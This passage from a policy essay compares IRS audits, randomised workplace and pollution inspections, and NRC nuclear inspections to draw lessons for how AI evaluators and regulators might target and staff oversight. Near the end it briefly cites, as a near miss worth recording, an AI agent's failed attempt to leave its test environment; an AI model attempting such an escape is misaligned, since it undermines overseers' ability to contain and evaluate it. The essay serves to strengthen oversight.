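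The other large gap was in "pass-through" businesses, such as partnerships, whose owners pay tax on the profits through their personal returns. Auditors checked the owners' returns but rarely examined the businesses' accounts. They found that sole traders, whose accounts they did examine, had failed to report 37% of their business income, while owners of pass-through businesses appeared to have failed to report 5%. An earlier programme directly audited 4,515 randomly selected S corporations, one type of pass-through business, and put the share of unreported income at 19.5%.

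Even the direct audits probably missed some under-reported income. Large S corporations owned by the top 0.1% seemed to under-report only about 5% of their income. Yet when the IRS required people to disclose their use of a suspect insurance scheme, the disclosures showed that participation rose steeply with income, and that almost all participants among the richest owners had large S corporations.

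No data set measures the missing income directly, so Guyton and colleagues estimated it from outside evidence under three sets of assumptions. For offshore accounts, they multiplied the wealth Americans held in tax havens by the share hidden from the IRS and by a rate of return. In the central case, $1,058 billion × 95% × 6% gives about $60 billion of unreported income a year. They divided this among income groups using the declared accounts and an earlier estimate for Scandinavian taxpayers, based on records leaked from HSBC Switzerland. For pass-through businesses, they applied an under-reporting rate to the income owners had declared, then subtracted what random audits had already caught to avoid double counting.

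| | Random audits alone | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth in tax havens | | $750 billion | $1,058 billion | $1.5 trillion |
| Share of it hidden | | 85% | 95% | 100% |
| Yearly taxable return | | 4.65% | 6% | 11% |
| Pass-through business income not reported | | 19.5% | 20% | 26% |
| Top 1%: share of own income not reported | 2.3% | 5.6% | 9.2% | 14.9% |
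| Top 1%: share of all unreported income | 11.4% | 20.7% | 33.0% | 44.2% |

The range is wide, and the central column is not a measurement. But even under the low estimate, the rate of evasion among the top 1% more than doubles. Bank reports that foreign institutions have had to file since 2014 agree fairly well with the central assumptions about offshore wealth.

The IRS estimates what its auditors miss by comparing them with one another, assuming that the best of them find everything, and scaling up the results of the rest. This raises estimated under-reporting from about 4% of income to nearly 11%. The method can account for income that a careful auditor finds and a careless one overlooks, but not for income that every auditor misses because none of them has the bank's records.

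Guyton and colleagues also explain why the gap was at the top. Hiding income through shell companies has a largely fixed cost, which is too high for someone hiding $5,000 but trivial for someone hiding $5 million. Frequent audits make the expense more worthwhile if auditors can't detect the concealment. In the paper's model, concealment makes it more expensive to recover money from the rich, so an agency that maximises revenue on a fixed budget audits fewer of them and may audit more poor people instead. The yield from auditing the rich is low partly because of the agency's own tools, so better tools can reverse this decision. Guyton and colleagues cite a later study of ordinary audits, which found that auditing complex partnerships brought in $20 for every $1 spent, twice as much as auditing simple ones.

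### Rewarding what can be counted

An inspectorate that ranks work by measured yield may also change how its staff behave. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can measure the results of some better than others. Paying for measured results makes the worker try harder at those tasks, but if the tasks compete for the same hours, the worker puts less effort into the ones that nobody measures.

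Suppose an auditor on a fixed salary works 40 hours a week and divides them as her manager asks, 20 on routine returns and 20 on learning how a new kind of shell company works. If the manager then offers a small bonus for each fault she finds this year, every hour she moves to routine returns earns her something, and she may stop studying the shell company altogether. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that an employer should weaken the rewards for one task when the others are hard to measure, and sometimes pay a flat wage even if the first task's results can be measured perfectly. Alternatively, the employer can give the measurable tasks to some staff and the rest to others.

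The IRS Restructuring and Reform Act of 1998 bars the agency from using enforcement results, such as the amount of tax collected, to evaluate its employees. The ban is mainly meant to protect taxpayers from overzealous collectors, and it doesn't stop politicians from judging the agency as a whole by its revenue.

### Enforcement staff up to 2026

The loss of auditors in recent IRS cuts is hard to see in the headline figures. Journal of Accountancy, citing a review by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reports that the IRS had 20,098 examination and collection staff at the end of fiscal 2023. New funding raised the number to 27,217 a year later. It fell to 19,612 by the end of fiscal 2025 and to 17,517 by 10 January 2026, a drop of 36% from the peak. Those who left included 3,864 revenue agents, who audit the more complicated returns. They made up about a third of all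 revenue agents, according to Accounting Today's *IRS needed to backfill thousands of jobs after cutbacks*.

The IRS division that audits small businesses and the self-employed usually brings in the most enforcement revenue. It stopped opening new audits from March to September 2025 because it didn't know what staff it would have (The Fiscal Times, *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump's Staffing Cuts*, 2026). Overall, the IRS started 30% fewer audits of individuals than in the previous year, and 27% fewer of people with incomes above $400,000. Accounting Today reports that audit revenue rose 41% in fiscal 2024, when staffing grew, and then fell 35%. Audits often take years, so part of each change must come from cases that began earlier.

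Total tax receipts still reached a record. Collection revenue, which comes from pursuing unpaid bills rather than from audits, rose by 17% between fiscal 2023 and 2025, mainly because the IRS had resumed its automated letters. It sent 3.2 million of them to people who had not filed returns, up from none in 2023. Total enforcement revenue therefore fell by only 5% in fiscal 2025, or almost $5 billion, according to Reuters' *Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*. Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue then rose by 12% in the first five months of fiscal 2026. These figures are compatible with serious damage to auditing, because letters bring in money quickly, while the audits not opened in 2025 would have brought it in later.

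When the cuts began, the Budget Lab at Yale estimated their delayed cost. In figures cited by the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, it forecast a net revenue loss over ten years of $198 billion if 22,000 staff left and $286 billion if 43,000 did. By January 2026 about 31,000 had left and the IRS had hired some 2,000, so the actual reduction was between the two cases. The Budget Lab warned that taxpayers might also become less honest as enforcement weakened.

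### From tax returns to AI systems

An AI evaluator has no revenue to count, so it must estimate the harm it prevented, with no accounts to check the estimate against later. Staff time is easier to measure. Few published AI evaluations report how many hours they took, but an evaluation team could log its hours by task, as the IRS does. The team would probably also find that an additional test takes less time than the average test, because it can reuse the secure access to a model that it arranged for the first. Cutting the second test would therefore save less time than the average suggests.

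Tax audits also differ from AI evaluations in whether the harm from a missed problem can be reversed and who bears it. If the IRS misses unpaid tax this year, it can often recover the money later with interest, and the government that loses the money also pays the auditors. A dangerous AI model might injure people who are neither its evaluator nor its developer, and a later audit can't undo a death. An AI evaluator therefore has more reason to check before release, even when a later check would take less staff time.

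Some of the most useful methods don't work with only a handful of frontier developers. Auditors would learn almost nothing about how common faults are by picking a few at random, and too few developers would be left over to serve as a comparison group. The deterrent effect of AI evaluations is therefore unknown, and it would be wrong to borrow the threefold figure from tax, where the audited person files again every year and faces penalties for cheating. Random sampling is more promising inside a company, which may have millions of conversations, thousands of logged agent runs and hundreds of internal safety decisions. An auditor could give suspicious records a high chance of selection and the rest a small one, as in the example of the 1,000 firms. Deployed hiring tools may also be numerous enough to sample, though a sample would still miss very rare faults.

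The incentive problem is probably worse in AI than in tax. Raising revenue is a large part of a tax agency's purpose, but the number of faults an AI auditor finds is a poor guide to the harm averted. One remedy is to separate the measurable work from the rest, but a team of six may have too few specialists to do this.

When an AI audit finds few problems, the reason may be weak tools rather than a safe system. Having a second evaluator repeat the test won't show which if neither has the access needed to find the problems, just as comparing IRS auditors couldn't reveal hidden bank accounts. Evaluators can instead use the method that exposed the gap in tax audits. When an incident or a whistleblower reveals a fault, they can look up every earlier check of that system and record whether it should have caught the fault. If checks had caught only two of 20 such faults, the detection rate would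 be about 10%, and a clean result from the same checks would deserve little weight. The true rate could be even lower, because the faults that come to light are probably easier to find than those that stay hidden.

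## Workplace and pollution inspections in randomised trials

Workplace safety inspectors can count injuries, and pollution inspectors can measure emissions. Injuries are closer than tax revenue is to the harm AI evaluators hope to prevent. Regulators in the United States and India have also chosen some inspection sites at random, so researchers can estimate the effects of those inspections.

### Random safety inspections in California

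From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, randomly selected firms in dangerous industries for inspection. In *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) used this random selection to test whether inspections made workers safer. Data from non-random inspections would be misleading, as with tax audits, because inspectors often visit firms that have just had an accident, and injuries there usually fall afterwards even without an inspection.

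The study compared changes in injuries at 409 randomly inspected firms and 409 others, each matched to an inspected firm by industry, region and, where more than one firm qualified, number of employees. The researchers counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than from the logs that firms must keep, because inspectors often tell firms to keep better logs, which then include more injuries. In the late 1980s, the reported injury rates of very large factories more than doubled after a few of them were heavily fined for poor record-keeping.

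In testimony to Congress under the same title, Levine (2012) reported that inspections reduced annual injuries by 9.4% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The decline in injuries appeared to last at least five years, the longest period studied. Employment grew 2.7% more at the inspected firms, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5% to 5.8%, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The interval for sales ran from −8.4% to 8.8%, which is too wide to exclude a serious loss. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could be due to chance.

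Claims at these firms averaged $25,253 a year, so a 26% reduction saves about $33,000 over five years. Employers also lose production and have to train replacements. Levine put the total saving at $98,000 to $197,000 per inspection, using an insurer's estimate that these indirect costs are $2 to $5 for every dollar of claims. If costs fell by only 9.4%, as the number of injuries did, the same calculation would give $36,000 to $71,000.

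Levine compared the design to a clinical trial. The Department of Labor's CLEAR, a service that grades labour research, rated the evidence only "moderate". The researchers didn't have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they had to choose comparison firms from all uninspected firms. Some of these may have been firms that Cal/OSHA selected but inspectors chose not to visit. But the inspected and comparison firms had similar injury trends beforehand, so this probably doesn't explain much of the result.

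### A national lottery among the worst records

The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ran a larger lottery. From 1999 to 2014, its Site-Specific Targeting programme used a yearly survey of 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces in hazardous industries. OSHA put the 3,500 or so with the highest injury rates on a primary list and roughly the next 7,000 on a secondary list. The rates were two years old when it made the lists. Each local office estimated how many workplaces it could visit, and software drew that number at random from the primary list. Offices that finished the primary list moved on to the secondary one.

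Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, compared workplaces that the software drew from the lists with others on the same lists. Their data covered 16,141 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists. Four years after the draw, inspectors had visited 78% of the drawn workplaces and 28% of the others.

Being selected for inspection reduced serious injuries, those that keep someone off work, by about 3.5%. Inspection rates in the two groups differed by an average of about 50 percentage points over the whole period, so dividing 3.5% by 0.5 gives a reduction of 7% per inspection. Johnson and colleagues' correction gives 9%, or 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years. They estimated that each serious injury cost society about $53,500, which makes an inspection worth roughly $125,000, or 35 times what it cost OSHA.

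*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, by Arnold Ventures, a foundation that funded the study, is more cautious. It relies on the analysis the researchers had specified in advance, in which an inspection reduced serious injuries by 4%, or 0.8 injuries. The p-value was 0.07, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur 7% of the time if inspections had no effect. The foundation called the result highly suggestive but not yet strong evidence, and noted that the 4% was conservative because it did not account for inspections in the comparison group.

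The Department of Labor's own *Evaluation of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's Site-Specific Targeting Program* found no statistically significant effects, either in a randomised trial or in a comparison of workplaces just above and below the cutoff for inspection. But the trial had only 2,520 worksites, about a sixth as many cases as the other study, and could easily have missed an effect of a few per cent. Inspections probably do prevent injuries, though perhaps fewer than the headline figure. Even if an inspection prevented 0.8 injuries, that would be worth about $43,000, over 12 times its $3,400 cost.

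Workplaces seem to have improved only when inspected. Johnson and colleagues compared workplaces with injury rates just above and just below the cutoff for the primary list. Being just above it raised the chance of an inspection by 31 percentage points. Yet among workplaces not selected in the lottery, those just above the cutoff had about as many injuries the next year as those just below. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a small deterrence effect. There was also little reason to expect one, because OSHA didn't tell workplaces they were on the list until an inspector arrived unannounced.

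Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, found that one OSHA press release about a workplace with serious violations improved compliance at other workplaces as much as 210 additional inspections would have. An agency with few inspectors may therefore deter more violations by publishing its findings than by adding unpublicised inspections.

### Targeting by risk and targeting by effect

The workplace with the most injuries may not be the one where an inspection prevents the most. Suppose a foundry can expect 20 serious injuries over the next five years, but its managers already know the hazards and are replacing the machines. An inspection would prevent only 5% of the injuries, or one. A warehouse can expect 12 injuries, and nobody there has noticed that forklifts and pedestrians use the same aisle. An inspection would prevent 25% of them, or three. An agency that can inspect only one of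 them would choose the foundry if it targeted by risk and the warehouse if it targeted by effect. The worked allocation targets by effect, because L includes only the harm that finding the fault would prevent.

Johnson and colleagues simulated three other ways of choosing workplaces, with the same number of inspections. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

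| Rule for choosing workplaces | Information needed | Injuries averted, relative to OSHA's rule |
|---|---|---|
| OSHA's rule: highest recent injury rates, then a lottery | One year's injury rates | 1 |
| Most injuries in the past | Four years of injury records | 1.9 |
| Most injuries predicted | Injury records and details of each workplace | 2.1 |
| Largest predicted effect of an inspection | The same, plus results from a past lottery | 2.2 |

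For the last two rules, the researchers trained prediction models on half of the randomised cases. One model, trained on uninspected workplaces, predicted how many injuries to expect without a visit. Another compared selected workplaces with similar ones that the lottery had not selected, and predicted how much a visit would change that number. Both used details such as industry, working hours, past inspections and how promptly the firm paid its bills. The researchers then ranked the other half of the cases and measured how much better the selected workplaces near the top had done than the unselected ones there. They repeated this with 250 different splits of the data.

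Most of the gain came from the simplest alternative, a four-year average, which needs no machine learning. Injuries vary a lot from year to year, so a workplace can get onto OSHA's list because of one bad year and have already fixed the problem when the inspector arrives. An average over four years is less sensitive to one bad year. The simulated rules also ranked workplaces by their number of injuries instead of the rate per worker. That probably favoured larger sites, where the same percentage improvement protects more people.

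Targeting by effect did only slightly better than targeting by predicted injuries. In a separate test on the 2007 to 2010 lists, it did slightly worse, although the margins of error were too wide to tell the two apart. A workplace with more injuries has more to prevent, so the two rankings often agree. Predicted effects are also harder to check. Researchers can compare predicted injuries with the injuries that later occurred, but nobody can observe the same workplace both with and without an inspection. An inspectorate could therefore begin by targeting by predicted injuries, provided it watches for places like the foundry, where visits change little.

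The Regulatory Review's *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* estimates that better targeting could have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade. It also acknowledges that firms may object to being chosen by a model nobody can explain. The four-year rule avoids that objection and would have captured most of the benefit.

All of these rules depend on injury records, which can mislead. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* describes OSHA data in which targeting by injury rate alone sent inspectors to many fully compliant firms. It missed firms that reported their injuries inaccurately and firms whose dangerous conditions hadn't yet caused grave harm. In 2012 the Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting Program Has Limitations on Targeting and Inspecting High-Risk Worksites* also found that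 the programme left out some of the industries and worksites with the most serious injuries.

OSHA's current rules deal with part of this problem. Under the May 2025 update (Department of Labor, 2025), OSHA may still choose a workplace for its high injury rate. Claims Journal (2025) reports that it may also choose one whose rate has been rising over three years, is suspiciously far below the industry average, or is missing because the firm never filed its form. Firms therefore have less to gain from hiding injuries. But a workplace with an ordinary record and a hazard that hasn't yet hurt anyone meets none of these criteria.

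### Doubling the inspections in Gujarat

Extra inspections achieved much less in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with the state's pollution regulator on a trial with 960 plants. This trial was separate from a Gujarat experiment on who pays auditors. The regulator doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants, which raised it to the minimum the rules already prescribed. The regulator still chose where to make its usual visits, but it had to assign the extra ones at random.

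The trial increased inspections and citations, the usual measures of an inspectorate's work, but plants in the treatment group complied with pollution standards only slightly more than before. In a 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues report that these plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for breaking the standards. But the regulator was no more likely to discover extreme polluters, whose emissions were at least five times the limit.

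The extreme polluters mattered because they bore most of the costs of regulation. A plant moderately over the limit might get a citation, but it had little to fear from one. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the average inspection cost a treatment plant about half as much as it cost a control plant. If treatment plants received twice as many inspections at half the cost each, their total cost hardly changed, so they had little new reason to spend money on cutting emissions.

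According to the model that Duflo and colleagues fitted to the trial data, the visits the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. The model also indicates that the regulator visited half of the plants less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Even so, the regulator had poor information about how much each plant polluted, and better monitoring would have reduced emissions further.

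Inspectors with poor information can still do much better than a lottery. Suppose 10 of 100 plants are extreme polluters, and the inspectors suspect 20 plants, including six of those ten. A visit to a suspected plant finds an extreme polluter 30% of the time, compared with 10% for a plant drawn at random from all 100. But the inspectors overlook the other four extreme polluters, and random visits to the 80 unsuspected plants would find one only 5% of the time. A cheap monitor on each chimney could reveal all four without using up dozens of visits.

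### Why random visits helped in one place and not the other

The two trials compared random inspections with different baselines. In California, most comparison firms were not inspected, so the study measured the benefit of an inspection over none. In Gujarat, the regulator was already inspecting the plants it most suspected, and the trial added random inspections. These went largely to plants that inspectors had chosen not to inspect, so their return was low, even though the average inspection was worth much more.

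Cal/OSHA also held its lottery within industries already known to be dangerous, and OSHA held its national lottery among workplaces with some of the worst injury records. Both agencies used what they knew to draw up a list, then chose from it at random. Random choice does little to weaken targeting when the agency can't tell which workplaces on its list are worse. In Gujarat, the inspectors could often tell which plants were worse, but the extra visits were assigned without using that knowledge.

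The consequences of a moderate violation differed too. OSHA inspectors can issue a citation for an ordinary hazard, usually with a fine, which OSHA often reduces if the employer fixes the problem immediately. Employers may also want to fix hazards because they bear part of the cost of injuries. A polluting plant would pay for cleaner equipment while its neighbours got most of the benefit, so it had less reason to act without a penalty. Both explanations fit the evidence, but neither trial was designed to distinguish between them.

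An AI regulator that can punish only extreme violations might therefore gain little by doubling its document reviews. The number of findings would rise, as it did in Gujarat, but developers would behave much as before. The regulator would do better to concentrate staff on the cases it can act on, or to seek the power to impose modest penalties for ordinary violations before hiring more reviewers.

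### Outcome data for AI oversight

OSHA could compare rules for choosing which workplaces to inspect because it had injury records from tens of thousands of them, defined injuries similarly across sites, and could follow the same sites for years. AI regulators have no comparable data on frontier developers, because there are only a few of them, their models differ, and the worst harms may never have occurred. Regulators therefore cannot use past incidents to rank developers by the chance that their next model will help someone make a weapon.

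Even a fairly large group of sites may be too small for a trial. OSHA's lottery covered 16,141 cases, and its estimate of the effect of selection had a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so a similar trial with 160 sites would have a margin ten times as wide, around 33 points. It would probably fail to detect an improvement of 10% or even 20%.

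Medical AI is a more promising place to collect such data. Suppose 2,000 hospitals use software to detect cancer in scans. The hospitals often learn later whether a patient had cancer, so a regulator could list the sites where the software misses the most cases, randomly choose some to audit, and then compare the number of missed cancers at the audited and unaudited sites. It should take the outcomes from a cancer registry, if one exists, rather than from the hospitals' own error reports, because an audit might lead staff to report more errors, just as safety inspections lead firms to record more injuries.

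Hiring tools are also widely used, but their errors are harder to observe. An employer can see how well the people it hired perform, but it rarely learns whether a rejected applicant would have done well. A regulator could compare selection rates between groups of applicants across many employers, though a difference doesn't by itself show how many people the tool wrongly rejected.

Software fixes also spread between sites, unlike repairs to factory equipment. If an audit at one hospital finds a fault and the supplier corrects it in an update, every hospital with the same product benefits, including those in the comparison group. The trial would then show little difference between audited and unaudited hospitals, even if the audit had saved many lives. The regulator could avoid this by randomising products instead of hospitals, but 2,000 hospitals might share only a dozen products. It could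 still randomise hospitals to study faults in how each one sets up and uses the software.

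## Nuclear inspections that seldom find serious faults

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long spent about 2,000 hours a year inspecting a typical nuclear power site, and its inspectors rarely find a serious fault. They keep looking because a missed fault could contribute to a meltdown. In 2026 the NRC decided to cut these hours by more than a third, partly because some inspections find so little. The plants pay for the inspections, so the case also shows how full cost recovery works.

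### How the NRC inspects and rates a plant

The NRC has run its Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power* (2025), a review by Congress's auditors, every plant has full-time resident inspectors, usually two, who watch the control room, check equipment and respond to events. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to inspect areas such as engineering and radiation protection. Together they carry out the baseline inspection programme, the minimum that every plant receives whatever its record. Plants also report performance indicators each quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns.

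When inspectors find a fault, they first decide whether it is more than minor. The plant must correct minor faults, but they normally don't appear as findings in the public inspection report. Anything more serious gets a colour rating. For most faults in reactor equipment, the colour depends on how much the fault raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core.

| Colour | Added chance of core damage per year |
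|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a backup pump has a faulty valve, and analysts calculate that the fault raised the chance of core damage from 20 to 25 in a million. The increase is 5 in a million, so the finding is White. The NRC uses separate criteria for subjects such as security, where a fault is hard to express as a chance of core damage.

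The NRC uses the findings and indicators to place each reactor in one of five columns. Reactors in Column 1 have only Green results and receive only the baseline programme. One or two White results usually move a reactor to Column 2, and inspectors return to check that the plant has dealt with the cause. Worse results lead to larger team inspections, and in Column 5 the NRC can order the plant to shut down.

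Very few reactors leave Column 1. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts 90 of 95 reactors there for 2025 and the other five in Column 2. In 2019, when 94 of 98 were in Column 1, a writer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists compared the NRC to a teacher suspected of grade inflation. We can't tell from the columns alone whether the plants perform that well or the NRC rates them too generously.

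### Findings and hours

Michael King, the NRC's executive director for operations, reviewed 25 years of results when he proposed the cuts. The charts in King (2026), *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, show no more than about 30 findings above Green in any year from 2000 to 2024, compared with hundreds of Green ones. The average yearly number of findings above Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before. Changes to the security criteria explain some of that fall, but much of it came from plant improvements that made any single equipment failure less dangerous.

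The procedure with the most findings covers how well plants identify and fix their own problems. It produced 972 findings in ten years, of which 12 (about 1.2%) were White. The trend in Green findings is harder to interpret because inspections changed in ways that did not make plants safer. Green findings fell after 2015, when the NRC trained inspectors to apply the "more than minor" test more consistently, and reached a low in 2020, when the pandemic disrupted inspections.

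The baseline programme took about 2,165 hours per site in 2000. King compares that with roughly 2,000 hours before the cuts and argues that plants improved much faster than inspection shrank. Bradley Crowell, one of the five commissioners, objects in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that this comparison omits a rise to nearly 2,400 hours between 2007 and 2012, after which hours came back down.

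### The hole at Davis-Besse

The programme's worst failure came less than two years after it began, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The plant's cooling water contained boric acid, which helps to control the nuclear reaction. Water leaked through a cracked nozzle, one of the tubes through which control rods enter the reactor, and by March 2002 the acid had eaten through all 6.63 inches of the reactor vessel's steel lid, leaving a cavity of 20 to 30 square inches. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, which was not designed for the purpose, held back water at over 2,000 pounds per square inch. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have begun to lose its coolant.

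According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, workers found the cavity by chance. They were repairing the nozzle when it tipped sideways, which would have been impossible if the steel around it had been intact.

The NRC set up a task force to find out why nobody had prevented the damage. The *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report* traces the failure partly to a 1993 judgement. The industry had argued that plant staff would notice acid from a leaking nozzle long before it did serious damage, and the NRC had agreed without checking several of the main assumptions. Later tests showed that acid from leaks too small for the plants' instruments to measure could corrode steel at around four inches a year. Some NRC staff knew of these results, but most did not.

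Inspectors also had warnings from the plant itself. The senior resident inspector learned in spring 2000 that there were acid deposits on the reactor lid, but he did not tell his supervisor or follow it up. Other inspectors had seen separate signs of a leak, and the NRC never connected them. Managers and staff at the regional office were concentrating on other plants, which were under closer oversight because of known problems. The task force concluded that this had distracted managers and contributed to staffing and resource problems in overseeing Davis-Besse. A more focused inspection might have found the damage.

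In late 2001, after operators of similar plants had found cracks, the NRC asked Davis-Besse's operator to inspect the plant's nozzles by the end of the year. The company wanted to wait for the next refuelling shutdown. NRC staff began preparing an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002.

Nobody was hurt, but the plant stayed shut for two years. Repairs and replacement electricity cost its owner about $600 million. The NRC rated the finding Red and later fined the company $5.45 million. In 2006 the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution for misleading the NRC.

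Senior managers accepted 49 of the task force's 51 recommendations, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. One lesson applies to AI developers that admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a company's systems and staff. An on-site inspector at Davis-Besse knew about the deposits. An embedded evaluator may also see a warning sign and come to regard it as normal, so someone outside the developer should regularly review what the evaluator has seen.

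### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

The first cuts took effect in July 2025. Most inspection procedures allow a range in the number of samples, such as 16 to 24 areas for fire protection. Inspectors had usually aimed for the middle of the range, but the NRC told them to aim for the minimum. It also moved cybersecurity inspections from every two years to every three. King then proposed merging or shortening many of the procedures. The table gives his figures for a typical site with two reactors, including the 2025 changes.

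| Subject | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Problem-solving, indicators and events | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

The commissioners approved the plan in March 2026 with two main changes (Herrera 2026, *Staff Requirements*). They kept the team inspection of how plants find and fix their own problems, which King had wanted to abolish, but with a smaller team, a narrower scope and a visit every three years instead of every two. They also decided to hold the new engineering inspection every three years, although King had proposed holding it every year. In slides explaining the decision, NRC staff calculate that this reduces engineering inspection from 175 hours a year to about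 58. The total therefore falls to about 1,130 hours plus the time for the remaining team inspection.

The NRC's main reason is that plants have become safer. In *Commissioner Weaver's Comments on SECY-26-0014*, Douglas Weaver cites the backup equipment that plants installed after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, and falling numbers of unplanned shutdowns and serious findings. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* adds that inspecting some subjects took many hours and produced very few findings or safety benefits. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also required the agency to make inspections more efficient, and a presidential order of May 2025 directed it to reduce "unnecessary burdens".

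King's staff ranked procedures partly by findings per inspection hour, a measure that leaves out the stakes. The NRC did consider the stakes to some extent, cutting fire inspections only slightly because fires are a large part of the estimated risk of core damage. But it also cited a survey and the industry's good performance to justify shortening the review of boric acid corrosion, the hazard that nearly caused an accident at Davis-Besse.

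Some critics of the plan voted for most of it. King had noted that none of the 12 White findings came from the team inspection he wanted to abolish. Crowell replies that this argument misrepresents the inspection's purpose, which is to check that a plant's own system for catching problems works. Matthew Marzano makes a similar point about engineering inspections in *Commissioner Marzano's Vote on SECY-26-0014* (2026). These inspections measure how close equipment is to failing, so most of their findings are Green, and their benefit comes when an accident begins and the equipment has to work. Both commissioners wanted to keep the engineering inspection annual until the NRC had reviewed the results.

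In Nilsen (2026), *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has another nuclear meltdown*, former NRC chair Allison Macfarlane warns that the Fukushima disaster followed years of collusion between government and operator, including self-inspections that overlooked safety problems. An NRC employee told CNN, "We have found stuff the plants did not find," and called some of it significant.

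The NRC was already short of staff. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that the agency missed its target for completing baseline inspections in 2025, mainly because of a government shutdown. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed. Crowell told senators that the agency had lost 510 employees in 16 months and hired 59 (FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*). The new plan relies on the remaining inspectors to do extra inspections if a plant's performance declines, but they may not have time.

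### What a clean record can justify

American reactors have run for about 2,500 reactor-years since 2000 without a meltdown. Under the 3/n bound, the true rate could still be as high as one meltdown in about 830 reactor-years, or about one every nine years across 95 reactors. The accident record therefore can't show that plants are as safe as the NRC believes. The NRC relies instead on engineering models built on the assumption that pumps start and valves close, and inspectors check whether they do.

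Smaller events are common enough to count. King reports that "accident sequence precursors", events or equipment failures that substantially raised the chance of core damage, fell by about 60% over 25 years. Unplanned shutdowns fell by about half, despite a slight recent rise. These declines are good evidence that plants improved. AI regulators will have even fewer disasters to count, so they could collect reports of near misses, such as an AI agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment.

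But the improvement happened while inspectors were spending 2,000 hours or more at each site. If plants maintain their equipment partly because they expect a visit, some of the improvement could disappear when visits become rarer. King acknowledges that the trends can't show exactly how many hours a plant needs. When NRC staff proposed an earlier round of cuts in 2019, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit, disputed the argument that good performance justified them (Truthdig's *Nuclear Agency Weighs Reducing Inspections to Cut Costs*).

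A clean record justifies fewer checks when the checks would probably have found any fault and the fault would have had little effect. The NRC's checks of performance indicators seem to meet both conditions. In 25 years, inspectors found very few errors in the plants' figures, and hardly any that would have changed a plant's column. A clean record is much weaker evidence when inspectors never looked where the fault was, as at Davis-Besse.

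Mock attacks on nuclear plants show how much the result depends on the test. In the 1990s the NRC sent teams to stage assaults that the guards knew about in advance. The attackers still caused a simulated meltdown at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. The NRC then closed the programme under industry pressure, but Congress required new exercises after the September 11 attacks. In April 2026 the NRC announced that it would phase out the exercises it leads. Lyman condemned the decision in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026).

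The NRC will find it hard to tell whether the 2026 cuts did any harm. It has also raised the threshold for a Green finding, which now generally requires some actual effect on the plant, so public reports will contain fewer findings even if nothing changes at the plants. The new programme covers every site, which leaves no comparison group. The NRC will review the engineering inspection after 24 months, but each site gets one only every three years, so about a third may not have had one by then. The NRC could get better evidence by keeping the old schedule at some randomly chosen sites, though with 54 sites it could detect only a large effect.

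### Planning from a chance of detection

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also runs inspections that almost never find anything. It checks that countries don't secretly divert nuclear material from civil uses to weapons. Its traditional method starts from a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium. The agency then chooses the chance of detection it wants, such as 90% for the most sensitive material, and works out how many items to check without estimating how likely the country is to cheat.

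Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 1 kg of plutonium. A thief would need eight cans. If inspectors check 50 cans at random, each missing can has a 75% chance of escaping the sample, and all eight escape with a probability of about 0.75^8, or 10%. Checking 50 cans therefore gives a 90% chance of detection. In general, the number to check is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

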